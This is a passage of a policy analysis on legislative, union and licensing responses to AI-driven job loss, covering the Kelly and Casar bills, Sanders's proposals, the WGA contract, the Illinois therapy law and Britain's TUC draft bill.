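Longer unemployment benefits also help well-paid professionals less than they might expect, because states cap weekly payments and adding weeks does not increase the weekly amount. If a state replaces half of a worker's pay up to $600 a week, a clerk who earned $800 a week would get $400, or 50 percent. An analyst who earned $1,850 would get $600, or 32 percent.

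Senator Mark Kelly's plan would charge the AI industry for a fund that supports training, paid work experience and stronger unemployment benefits. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) lists supporters such as the Teamsters, the American Federation of Teachers, a former president of Microsoft and several former officials. Of these, only the teachers' union represents a large group of professionals. Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, drew attention to the bill's national service jobs, which could give entry-level workers displaced by AI some of the experience they would have gained in an office.

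### How a tax on AI would affect different workers

Casar's bill, introduced in August 2026, would combine compensation with some restraint. It would tax large AI companies and use the money to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care for children and older people. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, so the jobs programme could grow when more people needed it. The Office of Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes the taxable amount, which comes to:

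taxable amount = the higher of (value of tokens sold) and (revenue from AI products)

Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, and companies bill customers by the token. Using the higher figure would make it harder for a company to reduce its tax by giving AI away with other products.

The tax would discourage automation if AI companies passed it on to customers. In an example with invented numbers, AI that costs $45,000 a year can do the work of either a clerk who costs $50,000 or an analyst who costs $120,000. A 20 percent tax raises the price of the AI to $54,000. The employer then saves money by keeping the clerk, but still saves $66,000 by replacing the analyst. At any realistic rate, the tax would therefore protect low-paid workers first, and highly paid professionals would have to rely on the new jobs. Many of those jobs, in fields such as construction and child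 care, would be very different from their old ones.

Casar introduced the bill with two other Democrats. The press release cites a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could cause unemployment on a scale not seen since the Great Depression. In this case, an AI executive's forecast seems to have helped support an argument that one might have expected displaced professionals to make themselves.

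### Demands to limit AI

On December 2, 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The speech had no legal effect because only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders's bill had not moved since going to a Senate committee in September.

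In a speech reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), Sanders mentioned the possible loss of many millions of jobs, but his greatest concern was that AI might escape human control. He also discussed recent technology outages, privacy, democracy and children's wellbeing, and presented the defeat of data centres at the midterms as a message to Congress. If the ban he demanded became law, it would be weak evidence that displaced professionals had influence, because so many other people want it for other reasons. It also might not save their jobs, because existing AI can do some of their work.

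In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano made a more direct proposal for workers, a 32-hour week with no cut in weekly pay or benefits, to share the gains from AI (Sataua (2026), in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers*). This would help people who keep their jobs, but it would help displaced workers only if employers hired more staff to cover the missing hours, and employers could use AI instead.

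The strictest limit on replacing workers was in another Connecticut bill, SB 435. It would have stopped public employers from using AI to take over the duties of unionised staff, and made the use of AI a mandatory subject of bargaining. Public-sector unions, many of whose members do office work, pressed for it. Business groups and state agencies objected. The state's administrative services department warned that most commercial software now contains AI, so the rule could restrict much ordinary purchasing. The bill reached the Senate's calendar but apparently did not become law, since Giella's December account of Connecticut's rules includes only Public Act 26-15.

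Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Sanders is due to chair the Senate committee responsible for labour. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will be able to hold hearings and votes, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

### What writers won by striking

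The Writers Guild of America, the union of film and television writers, obtained limits on AI without any new law. Its members went on strike for 148 days in 2023 over pay, staffing and AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios can't require a writer to use AI and must tell writers when material they receive came from AI. AI output also doesn't count as source material, so a studio can't generate a rough script and then treat the writer who rewrites it as merely adapting existing work. This protects the writer's credit and the payments that depend on it.

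The AI terms don't guarantee that studios will hire as many writers as before. But the same contract set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, which protects jobs more directly, whatever a studio's reason for cutting them.

Screenwriters are the clearest example of remote-capable professionals who won protection for themselves. They can write anywhere, and their work requires judgment. But they had advantages that most professionals lack. Unlike financial analysts, who would have to form a union before they could strike, screenwriters already had a single union that negotiates with nearly all the major studios and whose members can stop production together.

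The writers also struck while studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues argued that unions lose leverage once employers can replace their members with AI, and in 2023 AI could not write a script that a major studio would film. The contract ran only until May 1, 2026, so the guild had to bargain over AI again less than three years later, when studios had far more capable systems.

### What a licence can reserve for people

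Licensing protects a profession through law instead of a contract. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and notes. The state's branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the law, and legislators presented it mainly as a way to protect patients from dangerous chatbot advice.

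Therapists gain from a rule that keeps AI companies out of their market, but legislators may have passed it only to protect patients, so it is hard to measure the profession's influence. Professional bodies are probably most persuasive when their members' interests coincide with the public's. An association of tax preparers could make a similar argument about costly errors, while an association of advertising copywriters would struggle to show that anyone is in danger.

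Unlike the writers' contract, the Illinois law applies to every company that offers therapy in the state, whether or not its staff belong to a union, and it doesn't expire after three years. But it is easier to avoid in one respect, because it restricts services offered as therapy. People can still describe their problems to a general-purpose chatbot, and some of them will then never look for a therapist.

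Both kinds of protection can leave beginners exposed to displacement. A rule that reserves decisions for licensed people protects those who already have a licence, but they can still use AI for the routine tasks that trainees used to do. The IRS guidelines on AI in tax preparation have the same weakness.

### Britain's union bill

In Britain the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most large unions belong, produced a draft bill in April 2024. It would have made employers assess the risks of AI and consult workers before using it for important decisions about them, such as hiring and dismissal. Workers could have demanded an explanation and a human review of those decisions. The Labour government elected that July did not include the TUC's plan in its main employment reform, which became law in December 2025.

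Even the most detailed union proposal in Britain offered professionals more protection from unfair treatment by AI than from replacement by it. The draft dealt mostly with the use of AI to manage workers. It would have let workers challenge a dismissal recommended by an algorithm, but an employer could still have consulted the staff, bought software to do their work and made them redundant.

### Whose influence the measures reflect

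California's unions sponsored a disclosure law and got it. Connecticut's unions asked for bargaining rights and limits on replacing staff, but got a law that contains a question about layoffs instead. These two cases suggest that union federations can win information about AI more easily than control over it. The federations represent some professionals, including teachers and public employees, but few American programmers, accountants or financial analysts belong to a union.

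New York's layoff question and the federal data bills look more like politicians acting before large job losses appeared. They had good reason to do so, since nearly 80 percent of Americans in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll cited by Blake considered it very or extremely important to protect workers in the age of AI. That is a much larger group than the professionals whose jobs are exposed.

Early action doesn't rule out professional influence, because a government that expects displaced professionals to cause trouble may give them something before they organise or publicly ask for it. But such a government would probably offer something they value. Adding a question to a layoff form is easy for politicians and gives a displaced accountant no income, so it is poor evidence that the government feared professionals.

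The writers and therapists did better because they were organised before AI threatened their work, and because a contract or licence already governed who could do it. Most people in exposed occupations would have to organise and secure such rules from scratch. This would be especially hard for customer service representatives, who account for many of the jobs lost so far, because employers can replace them without breaking any licensing rule.
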